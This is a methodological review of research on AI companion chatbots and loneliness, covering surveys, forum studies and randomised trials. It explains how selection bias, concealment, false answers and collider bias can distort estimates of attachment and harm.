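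Folk and Dunn's finding that chatbot use preceded isolation also depends on how they measured loneliness. It came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not precede any significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a few months of chatting might change how isolated people feel without changing their more stable view of their social lives. That is plausible, but an effect that appears on one question and not on a broader scale could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

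### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Once the team accounted for earlier well-being and later use, how intensely people used chatbots at the start, how much they confided in them and whether they used them for companionship did not directly predict later well-being. People who were more engaged at the start tended to stay engaged, and those who were still engaged had slightly lower well-being. The resulting indirect associations between early engagement and later well-being were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

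The paper's subtitle attributes lower well-being to "lower human interaction", but the evidence for this is weaker than the year-long design suggests. The team asked about time spent with other people only in the follow-up survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. The data would look the same if someone's friends had moved away during the year and they had turned to Character.AI afterwards.

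Most of the people who did not return had left Prolific. Of the roughly 480 whom the team could still contact, about 92% answered. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the 439 who did were not a random sample of the original participants. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the results using each person's estimated chance of returning. This adjustment cannot correct for reasons for not returning that the baseline survey did not capture.

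The study provides better evidence on whether bonds grow. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions of the relationship sounded like companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). The one-off survey of Character.AI users had found almost no link between length of use and companionship. The newer figures compare the same people at two times, so the rise cannot be due to light users quitting. However, they cover only people who kept using chatbots, and another 108 people who returned to the study had stopped.

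### Replika users before and after joining a forum

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to look for change without recruiting participants. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the main Replika forum, and collected everything they posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums.

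For comparison, the team collected posts by users of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, or general forums about films and cute animals. They matched Replika users to people with similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress in the earlier year. They discarded people with extreme scores or too few counterparts, which left 1,984 Replika users. This may have removed some of the most unusual users, and perhaps some of the most attached.

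The team then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. Software classified posts by their wording. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that sounded lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, the share that sounded depressed by 1.3 to 1.8 points, and the share that sounded suicidal by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Replika users also wrote more about other people and, against two of the three groups, used more pleasant words when writing about grief.

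The loneliness result may reflect changes in the comparison groups more than an effect of Replika. The paper reports mean differences of 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups. These appear to be proportional changes from one year to the next. If so, lonely language hardly changed among Replika users and became rarer in the comparison groups. Matching can produce this pattern by itself. A film fan who resembles a Replika user because of one bad year will probably write more cheerfully the next year, while a Replika user who is always lonely will not. The result for suicidal language is harder to explain this way, because such language seems to have risen among Replika users as well as fallen in the comparison groups.

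People can also use Replika long before they join a forum about it. Someone could have talked to Replika every day since 2021 and first posted in February 2023, when the app abruptly lost its erotic role-play. Their "year before" would then be a year of using Replika, and their "year after" would begin with the loss of that feature. Others may join a forum because they are getting lonelier. Finally, only the later year includes posts in the Replika forums, where people talk about their feelings. The study therefore measures what changed when people began to discuss Replika in public, which is poor evidence of how using Replika affected them.

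### Trials that assign people a chatbot

Random assignment removes the problem of self-selection into chatbot use. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied how warmly a chatbot behaved. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot with a fellow student in a 2026 trial described by the Association for Psychological Science. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it.

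| Trial | People | What the researchers varied | Length | Main result of random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 analysed | Text or voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | 28 days | No significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika or word games | 21 days | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
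| UK AI Security Institute and Oxford | 2,028 | Cold to warm chatbots; emotional or political topics; memory or none | 4 weeks | Warmer chatbots increased attachment but did not change emotional or social health |
| Li and colleagues | University students | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell most with a fellow student; the chatbot did no better than a journal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more with 14 days |

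Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether daily chatting is better or worse than none. It can show only whether voice or topic made a difference, and neither had a significant effect on the four main outcomes. People who chose to chat for longer had worse outcomes, and this result drew more attention. But chat time was not randomised, so the result may only reflect who chose to chat more.

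The trial also lost many participants. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that 2,539 people enrolled. The team excluded those who missed tasks or surveys, and 101 who used the chatbot too little. These exclusions can undermine random assignment. For example, if lonely people found conversations on set topics dull and dropped out, the people left in that group would look less lonely regardless of any effect the conversations had.

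There is some sign that something like this happened in the study by Shi and colleagues. Before the month of conversations, 31.6% of those analysed in the personal-topics group would have chosen AI for discussing personal issues, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

Preferences then moved further apart. The share who would choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the open-topic group, but fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. Across the whole sample, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, and the differences between groups are large enough to take seriously. But these are stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whether people later confided in friends less.

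### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano come closer to testing companion apps, because their comparison group had no chatbot. Participants recruited on Prolific spent at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games and earned $110 for completing the study. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The effect Zhao and colleagues found was a quarter of that size, so the lack of a significant effect in Guingrich and Graziano's study does not rule out a small benefit or harm.

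The researchers also found that people who wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the wish for contact leads to these effects by making Replika seem more humanlike. But they randomly assigned who used Replika, not how humanlike it seemed, so this part of the study is correlational. Their main measure of impact also used the distance of each rating from neutral, whether the effect was helpful or harmful, so a large "impact" could mean that Replika had improved someone's relationships.

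### Making a chatbot warmer

The British trial shows most clearly that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment. The researchers altered a language model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. Participants, who resembled the UK adult population on census characteristics, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of those who started, 89% finished.

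People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, also by about 6 points. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm chatbot. People found the warmest version less appealing, perhaps because it seemed too emotional. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

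The trial found no sign that this attachment improved or damaged people's health over the month. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may mean that talking about politics helped. People who discussed politics all month ended up in better emotional health than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, while people who discussed emotional topics did not. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or to talk for a month.

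The paper also classes 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they felt increasingly sad at parting while liking the chatbot less. If sadness and liking each rose or fell independently and at random, a quarter of people would show this pattern, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

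### Chatbots against other people

In a trial by Li and colleagues, students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely than those who texted a supportive chatbot. According to Metko's summary in the newsletter BrainPost, the participants belonged to a group vulnerable to loneliness.

The trial may not have been an even comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that students in the human group had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends, which is a real advantage of people over chatbots but means the trial compared more than the quality of the conversations.

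Other experiments have had more favourable results. The same review cites evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term, including over a week, because people feel heard. It also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional well-being than students not assigned the app. An app designed to improve well-being may differ a lot from a romantic partner on Replika, so this result may not apply to many of the attachments that worry people.

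### Taking AI away from existing users

Zhao and colleagues recruited people who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The comparison group also gave up AI, but for only one day, so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same experiment.

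Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People without AI also reported seeing others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations). Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

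Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16, although people were free to use AI again. This is a little odd if going without AI had caused the improvement. People who had given it up for longer said they were still using it less, but their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey, so the larger difference could be due to chance or to who replied.

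Dropout was also uneven. About 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks finished the trial, compared with 74% of the others, probably because they could earn $80 for abstaining, while the others could earn less than $6. Zhao and colleagues report similar results after adjusting for this. But participants knew they had given up AI, and someone who expects to socialise more without it may remember doing so even if they didn't.

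The trial provides some evidence about ordinary use of assistants but little about attachment. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The recruitment criteria also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, presumably including people who regard a chatbot as their spouse.

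### Where the results conflict

Some of the disagreement is about short-term versus long-term effects. A chatbot could comfort someone after each conversation and still leave them more isolated after a year, if they spend fewer evenings with friends. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are better than nothing when a person is starving but a poor substitute for meals. This pattern would reconcile the relief found over a week with the results of the year-long survey, but nobody has shown both effects in the same people.

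The results also depend on the comparison group. Talking to a chatbot may be better than sitting alone, no better than keeping a journal and worse than texting a fellow student. These results can all be right, and which one matters depends on what a person would otherwise do with the time. A housebound man with no visitors, for example, may not have a fellow student to text.

Evidence about the amount of use is harder to reconcile. Fang and colleagues found that people who chatted more did worse, yet in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI helped heavy and light users about equally. Stopping helped people more if they had used ChatGPT for longer. Heavy chatting may therefore be partly a sign of distress, which would confound its link with worse outcomes. Alternatively, the effects may depend on what people use AI for, so that an hour of chatting about one's marriage has effects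 that an hour of debugging software does not.

Studies also disagree about which outcomes change. Isolation, social connection, loneliness and well-being overlap, but the year-long survey found a harmful association only with isolation, and the trial by Zhao and colleagues found an effect on loneliness but not on well-being. Where studies find effects on loneliness, the effects are small, so a few weeks of typical chatbot use is unlikely to make most people much lonelier. These results are weaker evidence about the minority who are attached.

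### Volunteers and attached users

Trials mostly give chatbots to people who had not sought an attachment to one. They therefore measure the average effect on people who agree to chat on a schedule for money. The effect may be different for someone like the man in Brazil, who chose his own AI partner.

Choice seems to affect how people experience a chatbot. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly gave them one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people whose conversations they analysed, those who chose AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than any other group did. Those who wanted a human but got AI rated it no more empathetic than people in the human groups rated their partners. Software rated the AI's replies about equally empathetic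 whether people had chosen AI or a human. Assigning chatbots at random could therefore understate how much they comfort people who want one, and perhaps how attached those people become.

Daily quotas also hide behaviour that defines attachment. A participant who must talk to Replika for ten minutes a day has less opportunity to show that she would seek it out when upset. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tried to address this by recruiting people who already had AI companions. They asked 110 of them to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of it had moved closer to their views of their own companions. This suggests that existing users might respond realistically to a study's chatbot, although similar ratings don't show that they would be equally upset to lose either one.

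Large trials include some people who already use chatbots for company, but usually too few to study separately. In the British trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. These daily users numbered about 80, or about 16 for each version of the chatbot.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a warm chatbot worsened the emotional health of one person in 25 by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the others. The average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the British trial's margin of error, so the trial would report no effect.

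## How selection and secrecy distort estimates of harm

Averages from surveys, forums and records can be wrong because harmed people may be more or less likely than others to take part, tell the truth or stay. The error can be large even when each of these differences is modest.

### Who takes part

Suppose that a chatbot has harmed 20% of the people attached to it. Harmed people join a study at rate *a* and unharmed people at rate *b*. The odds of harm are the number of harmed people divided by the number of unharmed people, and joining changes them like this:

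odds in the sample = true odds × *a*/*b*

The true odds of harm here are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If harmed people join half as often as unharmed people, the odds in the sample are 0.125 and the study finds harm in 11% of participants. If they join twice as often, the odds are 0.5 and the study finds harm in 33%.

The response rate does not appear in the formula. A survey that reaches 3% of harmed people and 3% of everyone else is right on average. One that reaches 40% of harmed people and 80% of everyone else gives an estimate of 11%. A low response rate leaves more room for *a* and *b* to differ, but it doesn't show that they do.

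A ratio of one half is not extreme. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) describe in *Collider scope* how UK Biobank, a large health study, invited about 9 million people and recruited about 5% of them. Among participants, 11% smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. By the formula above, smokers were about half as likely to join as non-smokers. Smoking is also much harder to hide than a romance with a chatbot.

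The wording of an invitation can also change the ratio. Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025), in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, randomly told members of a British probability panel that a survey was about either "Betting, lotteries and games" or "Health, wellbeing and recreation". The response rate was 41% in both groups, so comparing response rates would not have revealed any difference. But reported gambling was 4 percentage points higher among those who got the gambling invitation. Since about 68% of all respondents had gambled, that invitation raised the odds of reported gambling by about a fifth. The same change in odds would turn a true harm rate of 20% into an estimate of 23%. An invitation to a study of "AI relationships" might attract attached people in the same way, or put off those who are embarrassed.

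Several small differences can combine into a large one. Suppose harmed people are 20% less likely than others to admit an attachment, those who admit it are 20% less likely to join a study, and those who join are 20% less likely to stay. Harmed people are then about half as likely as others to remain in the sample (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and a true harm rate of 20% appears as 11%.

### Hidden users and false yeses

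Concealment makes a survey's count of users too low, and false yeses make it too high. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the arithmetic for medical tests, and it works equally well for survey questions:

observed rate = true rate × share of users who admit it + (1 − true rate) × share of non-users who wrongly say yes

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 adults, 50 of whom use a chatbot for company. If 60% of those users admit it, the survey counts 30 of them. If 2% of the other 950 adults wrongly say yes, that adds 19 people. The total is 49, or 4.9%, which is close to the true rate of 5%. But 39% of the people counted as users are not users, and 20 real users are missing.

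Mixing real and false users distorts any comparison between users and non-users. Suppose that 40% of real users and 20% of non-users are lonely. If the 19 false users are as lonely as other non-users, 32% of reported users will appear lonely, and the true gap of 20 points will shrink to 12. But if all 19 say yes to every question, including whether they are lonely, 63% of reported users will appear lonely, and the gap will grow to about 43 points.

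Harmed users may also be more likely than others to hide their use. Suppose that 10 of the 50 real users have come to harm, and that 3 of those 10 admit to using a chatbot for company, compared with 27 of the 40 unharmed users. Overall, 60% still admit it, but the survey would find harm in 10% of the real users who admit it, instead of the true 20%.

Researchers can turn the formula round to recover the true rate:

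true rate = (observed rate − false-yes rate) / (share who admit it − false-yes rate)

Edwards and colleagues apply this correction to a study in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants had a positive rapid test for HIV. After allowing for the test's errors, they estimate that 2.4% had the virus. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the study that checked the test included only 32 people without HIV.

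Attachment is even harder to measure, because no laboratory test can show who is attached. Suppose 4.9% of people say yes and 60% of users admit their use. If 1% of non-users falsely say yes, then 6.6% of people are really users. If 4% do, the figure is 1.6%. At 5%, the estimate is negative, so the assumptions must be wrong. Real false-yes rates can be higher than any of these. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 6% of the 11,114 Americans in an opt-in survey said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented.

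Sturgis and colleagues also measured how much people hold back from an interviewer. The share reporting any sign of gambling harm was 4.4 percentage points higher online than by telephone, an increase of roughly half. Some of this gap may come from differences in who answered, since fewer people agreed to the telephone interview, although the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. Only 2% of online respondents said they would have answered differently to an interviewer. People seem either unable to judge how much they would conceal or unwilling to say.

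### How a forum can create a false link

Selection can also change how two characteristics appear to be related. Munafò and colleagues explain this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins land independently, but someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads. Among the tosses that ring the bell, the coins therefore seem to be linked.

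A forum can work like the bell. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 chatbot users are lonely and 20% are strongly attached, and that loneliness and attachment are unrelated. Lonely users join a forum for company, attached users join to talk about their attachment, and few other users join.

| Users | In the population | Chance of joining | In the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely and attached | 60 | 50% | 30 |
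| Lonely only | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| Attached only | 140 | 50% | 70 |
| Neither | 560 | 5% | 28 |

In the population, 20% of both lonely and non-lonely users are attached. In the forum, 20% of lonely members are attached, compared with 71% of members who are not lonely. A researcher who studied only the forum might conclude that loneliness protects people from attachment.

Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's bias after a 1946 paper about hospital patients. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a professor who found in autopsy data that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. Its author and a physician showed that different death rates from the two diseases could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

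This bias may have affected some chatbot research. In Sahandi and Banks's survey of people who used AI socially, the most bonded users were the least lonely. Some people may have qualified for the survey because they were lonely and others because they had a bond, which would push the result in this direction. The lower loneliness could also be a real effect of having a companion.

### When selection does no damage

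Researchers often measure a link with an odds ratio, which here is the odds of attachment among lonely people divided by the odds among everyone else. A value of 1 means no link. If *p* is the chance of joining for each group, selection changes the odds ratio as follows:

odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × (*p*(both) × *p*(neither)) / (*p*(lonely only) × *p*(attached only))

In the forum above, the last part is (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.1, so the true odds ratio of 1 becomes 0.1.

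Selection leaves the odds ratio between loneliness and attachment unbiased if loneliness multiplies the chance of joining the forum by the same factor whether or not someone is attached. Suppose that 20% of lonely people and 20% of other people are attached, so the two characteristics are unrelated. Suppose also that the forum attracts 5% of people with neither characteristic, 10% of those who are only lonely, 20% of those who are only attached and 40% of those who are both. Loneliness then doubles the chance of joining for attached and unattached people alike. Half of the forum's lonely members are attached, and so are half of the others, so a survey of the forum would correctly find no association. It would still overstate how common attachment is, at 50% instead of 20%.

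*Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the same condition protects results for counts and for continuous measures, such as a well-being score. It does not protect risk ratios. Suppose that 20% of attached users and 10% of other users have come to harm, a risk ratio of 2. If harmed people in both groups are twice as likely as unharmed people to join a study, it will find harm in 33% of attached users and 18% of the others. The odds ratio is still 2.25, but the risk ratio has fallen to 1.8.

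If being both lonely and attached draws people in less than this multiplication predicts, the false link between loneliness and attachment is negative, as in the first forum. If the combination draws them in more, the false link is positive (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*). For example, a forum that appealed only to people who were both lonely and attached would make loneliness look like a cause of attachment.

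Griffith and colleagues give an example from early in the pandemic. Suppose hospitals tested all their health workers for COVID-19 but tested other people only when they were seriously ill. Among the people tested, health workers would appear to have milder disease, even if their work put them at greater risk. Clinicians could make the same error with chatbots if they asked every young patient about them but asked older patients only when something seemed badly wrong. Young patients would then seem less likely to come to harm.

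Mild selection usually distorts the link between two characteristics only slightly. Munafò and colleagues simulated a health study in which two characteristics affected who took part, and looked for a false link between one of them and a genetic score for the other. The largest average coefficient was 0.008 standard deviations, which was detectable only because the simulated sample had about half a million people. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users, chance would matter far more than a bias this small. But selection into companion forums is probably much stronger than selection into health studies, because most chatbot users have no reason to join a forum.

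### People who recover and people who are hurt

A chatbot looks safer than it is when users quit because it hurt them, and more harmful than it is when they quit because it helped them. Both errors can occur together. Suppose 100 lonely people start using a companion app. After a year, 30 feel better, 50 feel the same and 20 feel worse.

Suppose an app makes 30 of its 100 users feel better and 20 feel worse, and the other 50 feel the same as before. If 20 of those who feel better stop using the app because they no longer need it, a survey of the remaining 80 users finds that 25% feel worse and 13% feel better, so the app looks harmful. If 15 of those who feel worse also delete it, 77% of the remaining 65 users feel the same as before. A researcher might then conclude that the app has little effect on anyone, although it changed how half of the original users felt.

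Following people after they quit the chatbot solves this only if they stay in the study, and the behaviour being studied often affects who stays. In a British study of families that Munafò and colleagues describe, each extra cigarette a mother smoked per day before pregnancy lowered her odds of staying by about 3%, so a woman who smoked 20 more a day than another had just over half the other's odds of staying. Heavy chatbot users might also be more likely to drop out, as they were in the year-long study of Character.AI users.

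Dropout can also look like a change of mind. Hwang and colleagues kept about 76% of their participants for four weeks, and participants' views of the study's chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companions. If people who disliked the study's chatbot were more likely to leave, some of this convergence would appear even without anyone changing their mind.

Researchers can estimate how bad dropout would have to be to explain a result. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith, 2018) gives simple expressions for the largest bias that selection could cause under stated assumptions. A cruder calculation can be applied to the trial by Zhao and colleagues. At follow-up, people who had given up AI for two weeks were 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than people who had given it up for one day, but only 233 of 306 people in the two-week group and 209 of 319 in the one-day group replied.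 If the missing people in the two-week group were typical, dropout alone could produce this result only if the 110 missing people in the one-day group were about half a standard deviation less lonely than those who replied. That is a large gap, so dropout probably does not explain the whole difference.

### Likely errors by kind of study

The table gives the more likely direction of error for each kind of study, although a particular study can go the other way.

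| Kind of study | How common attachment looks | How common harm looks among attached people | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-panel survey | Too rare | Probably too rare | People conceal attachments, and harmed people may conceal more |
| Opt-in survey | Often too common, especially for romance | Uncertain | False yeses can outnumber hidden users |
| Survey of current users | No estimate | Too rare if hurt people quit; too common if recovered people quit | Former users are missing |
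| Supportive forum | No estimate | Too rare | Critics and unhappy users leave or never join |
| Product forum | No estimate | Too common | People post when something goes wrong |
| Interviews | No estimate | No estimate | Samples are small, and volunteers have something to say |
| Company records | Uncertain | Too rare | Software makes errors both ways, and much harm happens outside the chat |
| Psychiatric records | Too rare | Too common | Staff mostly note chatbots when they see a problem |
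| Lawsuits and news reports | Far too rare | Far too common | Only severe harm attracts lawyers and journalists |
| Study over time | No estimate | Too rare if people who get worse drop out | The missing people differ from those who stay |
| Randomised trial | No estimate | Probably too rare | Most volunteers are not attached before the trial |

Two studies whose samples are skewed in opposite directions can seem to contradict each other even when each describes its own sample correctly. Studies can also agree and both be wrong if their samples are skewed in the same way. A forum study and a survey recruited from the same forum, for example, would miss mostly the same people.

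### Wrong risk rates and false improvements

Gambling research shows how much uncertainty this can create for policy. The Gambling Commission's *New research on gambling survey estimates* (2025) lists three recent British estimates of the share of people with a gambling problem: 2.5%, 0.3% and 0.4%. For a population of a million adults, planners would plan treatment for 25,000 people under the highest estimate and 3,000 under the lowest. The three surveys used the same well-established questionnaire, but researchers studying chatbot attachment have not agreed on a definition of it.

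Differences in shame can make a safer product look more dangerous. Suppose that a romance app harms 20% of its attached users and a friendship app harms 15%. If shame makes harmed users of the romance app half as likely as its other attached users to take part in research, while harmed and unharmed users of the friendship app are equally likely to take part, a survey will find harm in about 11% of the romance app's users and 15% of the friendship app's. A regulator who relied on the survey would examine the friendship app first, even though the romance app harms a larger share of its attached users.

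Companies can also mistake distressed users leaving for users getting better. Suppose that 100 of an app's 1,000 users are in distress because of it. The company makes the chatbot colder, and 60 of the distressed users move to a rival app while everyone else stays. In the company's records, the share of users in distress would fall from 10% to about 4%, although nobody feels better.

Policy documents already rely on self-selected samples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a chart of why people use AI companions, based on the survey of 404 regular users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in which fun and curiosity came first. A chart based on the Chinese survey that recruited from companion communities would have put romance and emotional support first. The safety report is appropriately cautious about harm, noting that systematic studies are lacking and that there is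 no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. But a reader who remembered only the chart might think people use companions mainly for fun.

### Protecting the wrong groups

False answers can direct help to the wrong people. Careless or dishonest respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, and Pew Research Center found that opt-in survey errors were, on average, nearly twice as large for these groups as for the whole population. A charity that used such a survey to decide whom to help might spend money on a group that appeared to need it partly because other people had falsely claimed to belong to that group.

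Checks meant to remove bad respondents can remove the people who most need attention. Mercer tested a method that keeps only respondents whose names and addresses match a voter file. People who refused to give these details were less likely to show signs of answering carelessly, so the check mostly discarded good respondents. In a survey about chatbots, the same check would presumably also discard many people who hide an attachment to one.

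Forum research has the same difficulty with age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used accounts and posts to infer which posters were teenagers, but did not verify their ages. It could have missed a 15-year-old who never mentions school or parents, and safeguards based on the posts might suit only teenagers who make their age obvious.

### Warnings that could deepen secrecy

Some lawmakers want chatbots to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human, reasoning that people who remember this will be less likely to become attached to the chatbot. The State News (2026) describes a New York bill that would require a reminder at least every three hours, and a similar measure in California.

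Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee dispute this. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people disclose more to chatbots, and then become attached, because they believe something that isn't human won't judge or tease them. If so, reminding them that a chatbot isn't human might repeat what attracted them. The two researchers are also concerned that reminders could prompt more intimate disclosures, which lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). A reminder might also worsen the distress of someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

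Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends the opposite, advising states to replace one-time notices with regular reminders. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius published an opinion piece, not a trial, and they call for research on how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them, according to Michigan State University (2026). Their argument fits what many users say about judgement, but it doesn't show that reminders do more harm than good.

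A trial of reminders might miss their effect on attached users if, as in other trials, few of the volunteers were attached. If a warning implied that users' relationships with the AI were unhealthy, some attached users might hide their attachment by avoiding affectionate words that trigger the warning, or they might move to an app without one. The company would then record fewer signs of attachment and might conclude that the warning had worked.

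### When a biased sample is good enough

Some research questions don't need a representative sample. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* reports that Rothman and colleagues argued that researchers should avoid such samples, because studying several unrepresentative groups, such as different age groups, can reveal an effect that disappears when everyone is pooled. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* says the need for a representative sample depends on the study's purpose. Someone planning diabetes services needs one to estimate how many people have diabetes, but other kinds of research may not.

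One well-documented case can be enough to prove that a harm exists, and biased samples are useful for finding out what kinds of harm to look for. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) catalogues harms that occur alongside emotional reliance on AI companions. Treating the AI as a genuine companion occurred alongside a relational harm 27 times, more than any other form of emotional reliance, and some users became upset when the AI did not give them the attention or understanding they expected. Designers can act on these findings, but the count does not show that this form of reliance is the most dangerous, since people may do it or write about it more often.

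Whether a biased sample can reveal a mechanism depends on how people entered it. In a randomised trial, people volunteer before they know which chatbot they will get, so the trial can show that warmth increases attachment among those volunteers, provided dropout does not bias the comparison. The effect may be larger or smaller in other people. By contrast, people may join a forum because of what a chatbot did to them, and estimates of the link between loneliness and attachment can then be wrong even for the forum's members. Rothman's age groups avoid this problem because chatbot use does not affect age.

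Interviews and open-ended surveys fall in between. *Intimate Strangers by Design* recruited companion users from Reddit and acknowledges that their accounts show how they interpret their own use, but not whether companions improve well-being or deepen isolation. A user who says a chatbot stopped them from calling their friends may be right, or may have lost touch with those friends first.

A biased sample is least useful for showing that a harm is rare. None of the 82 Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's survey rated any of the app's effects as "very harmful". If 5% of all users would have done so and the 82 had been a random sample, the chance of finding none would have been about 1.5%. But if such users were a tenth as likely as others to be on the forum and answer the survey, the chance would have been about 65%. The survey is therefore compatible with a 5% rate of serious harm, which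 few companies would accept.

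## Ways to find hidden users and get truthful answers

To avoid these errors, researchers have to reach people who ignore advertisements and forums, and get honest answers from them. Researchers studying HIV, drug use and cheating have tried to do both for decades. Most of their methods are less suited to studying attachment to chatbots, because it is rarer than much of what they studied and can form without anyone else knowing.

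### Screening a random sample

A polling firm can ask everyone on a probability panel whether they use chatbots for company, then invite those who say yes to a longer survey. People joined the panel before they knew the topic, so this can reach users who would not answer an advertisement about AI relationships.

Finding enough of these users through a general survey requires screening a lot of people. Pew's survey of adults included only about 205 who used chatbots for companionship. If half of them said they hid it from their families, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, and larger for men or women alone. To find 1,000 such users at Pew's rate of 4%, a firm would have to screen about 25,000 people. To find 1,000 who use chatbots for romantic chat, which 2.4% of internet users reported in Elon's survey, it would need to screen about 42,000.

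Rainie and Husser needed far fewer interviews to find 1,000 companion users because they defined companion use broadly. Only about 90 of the 1,000 had used AI for romantic chat.

False yeses would waste some of this effort. If 4% of the people screened say yes, and 1% of non-users do so wrongly, about 240 of the 1,000 people found will not be users. Researchers could ask again a month later and keep only those who say yes twice. That would remove most careless respondents, but it would also remove people whose attachment had ended in the meantime.

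A cheaper option is to add one question to surveys that the panel already runs and build up a sample of users over a year or two. Both versions miss users who answer "no".

### Asking users to recruit one another

When no list of a hidden group exists, researchers often use respondent-driven sampling, in which members recruit other members. *Evaluation of the role of location and distance in recruitment* describes the steps. Researchers pick a few first participants, called seeds, and give each about three coupons to pass on to others in the group. Recruits who take part receive coupons too. Participants earn one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit. Recruitment continues in waves until the sample is big enough or its make-up stops changing.

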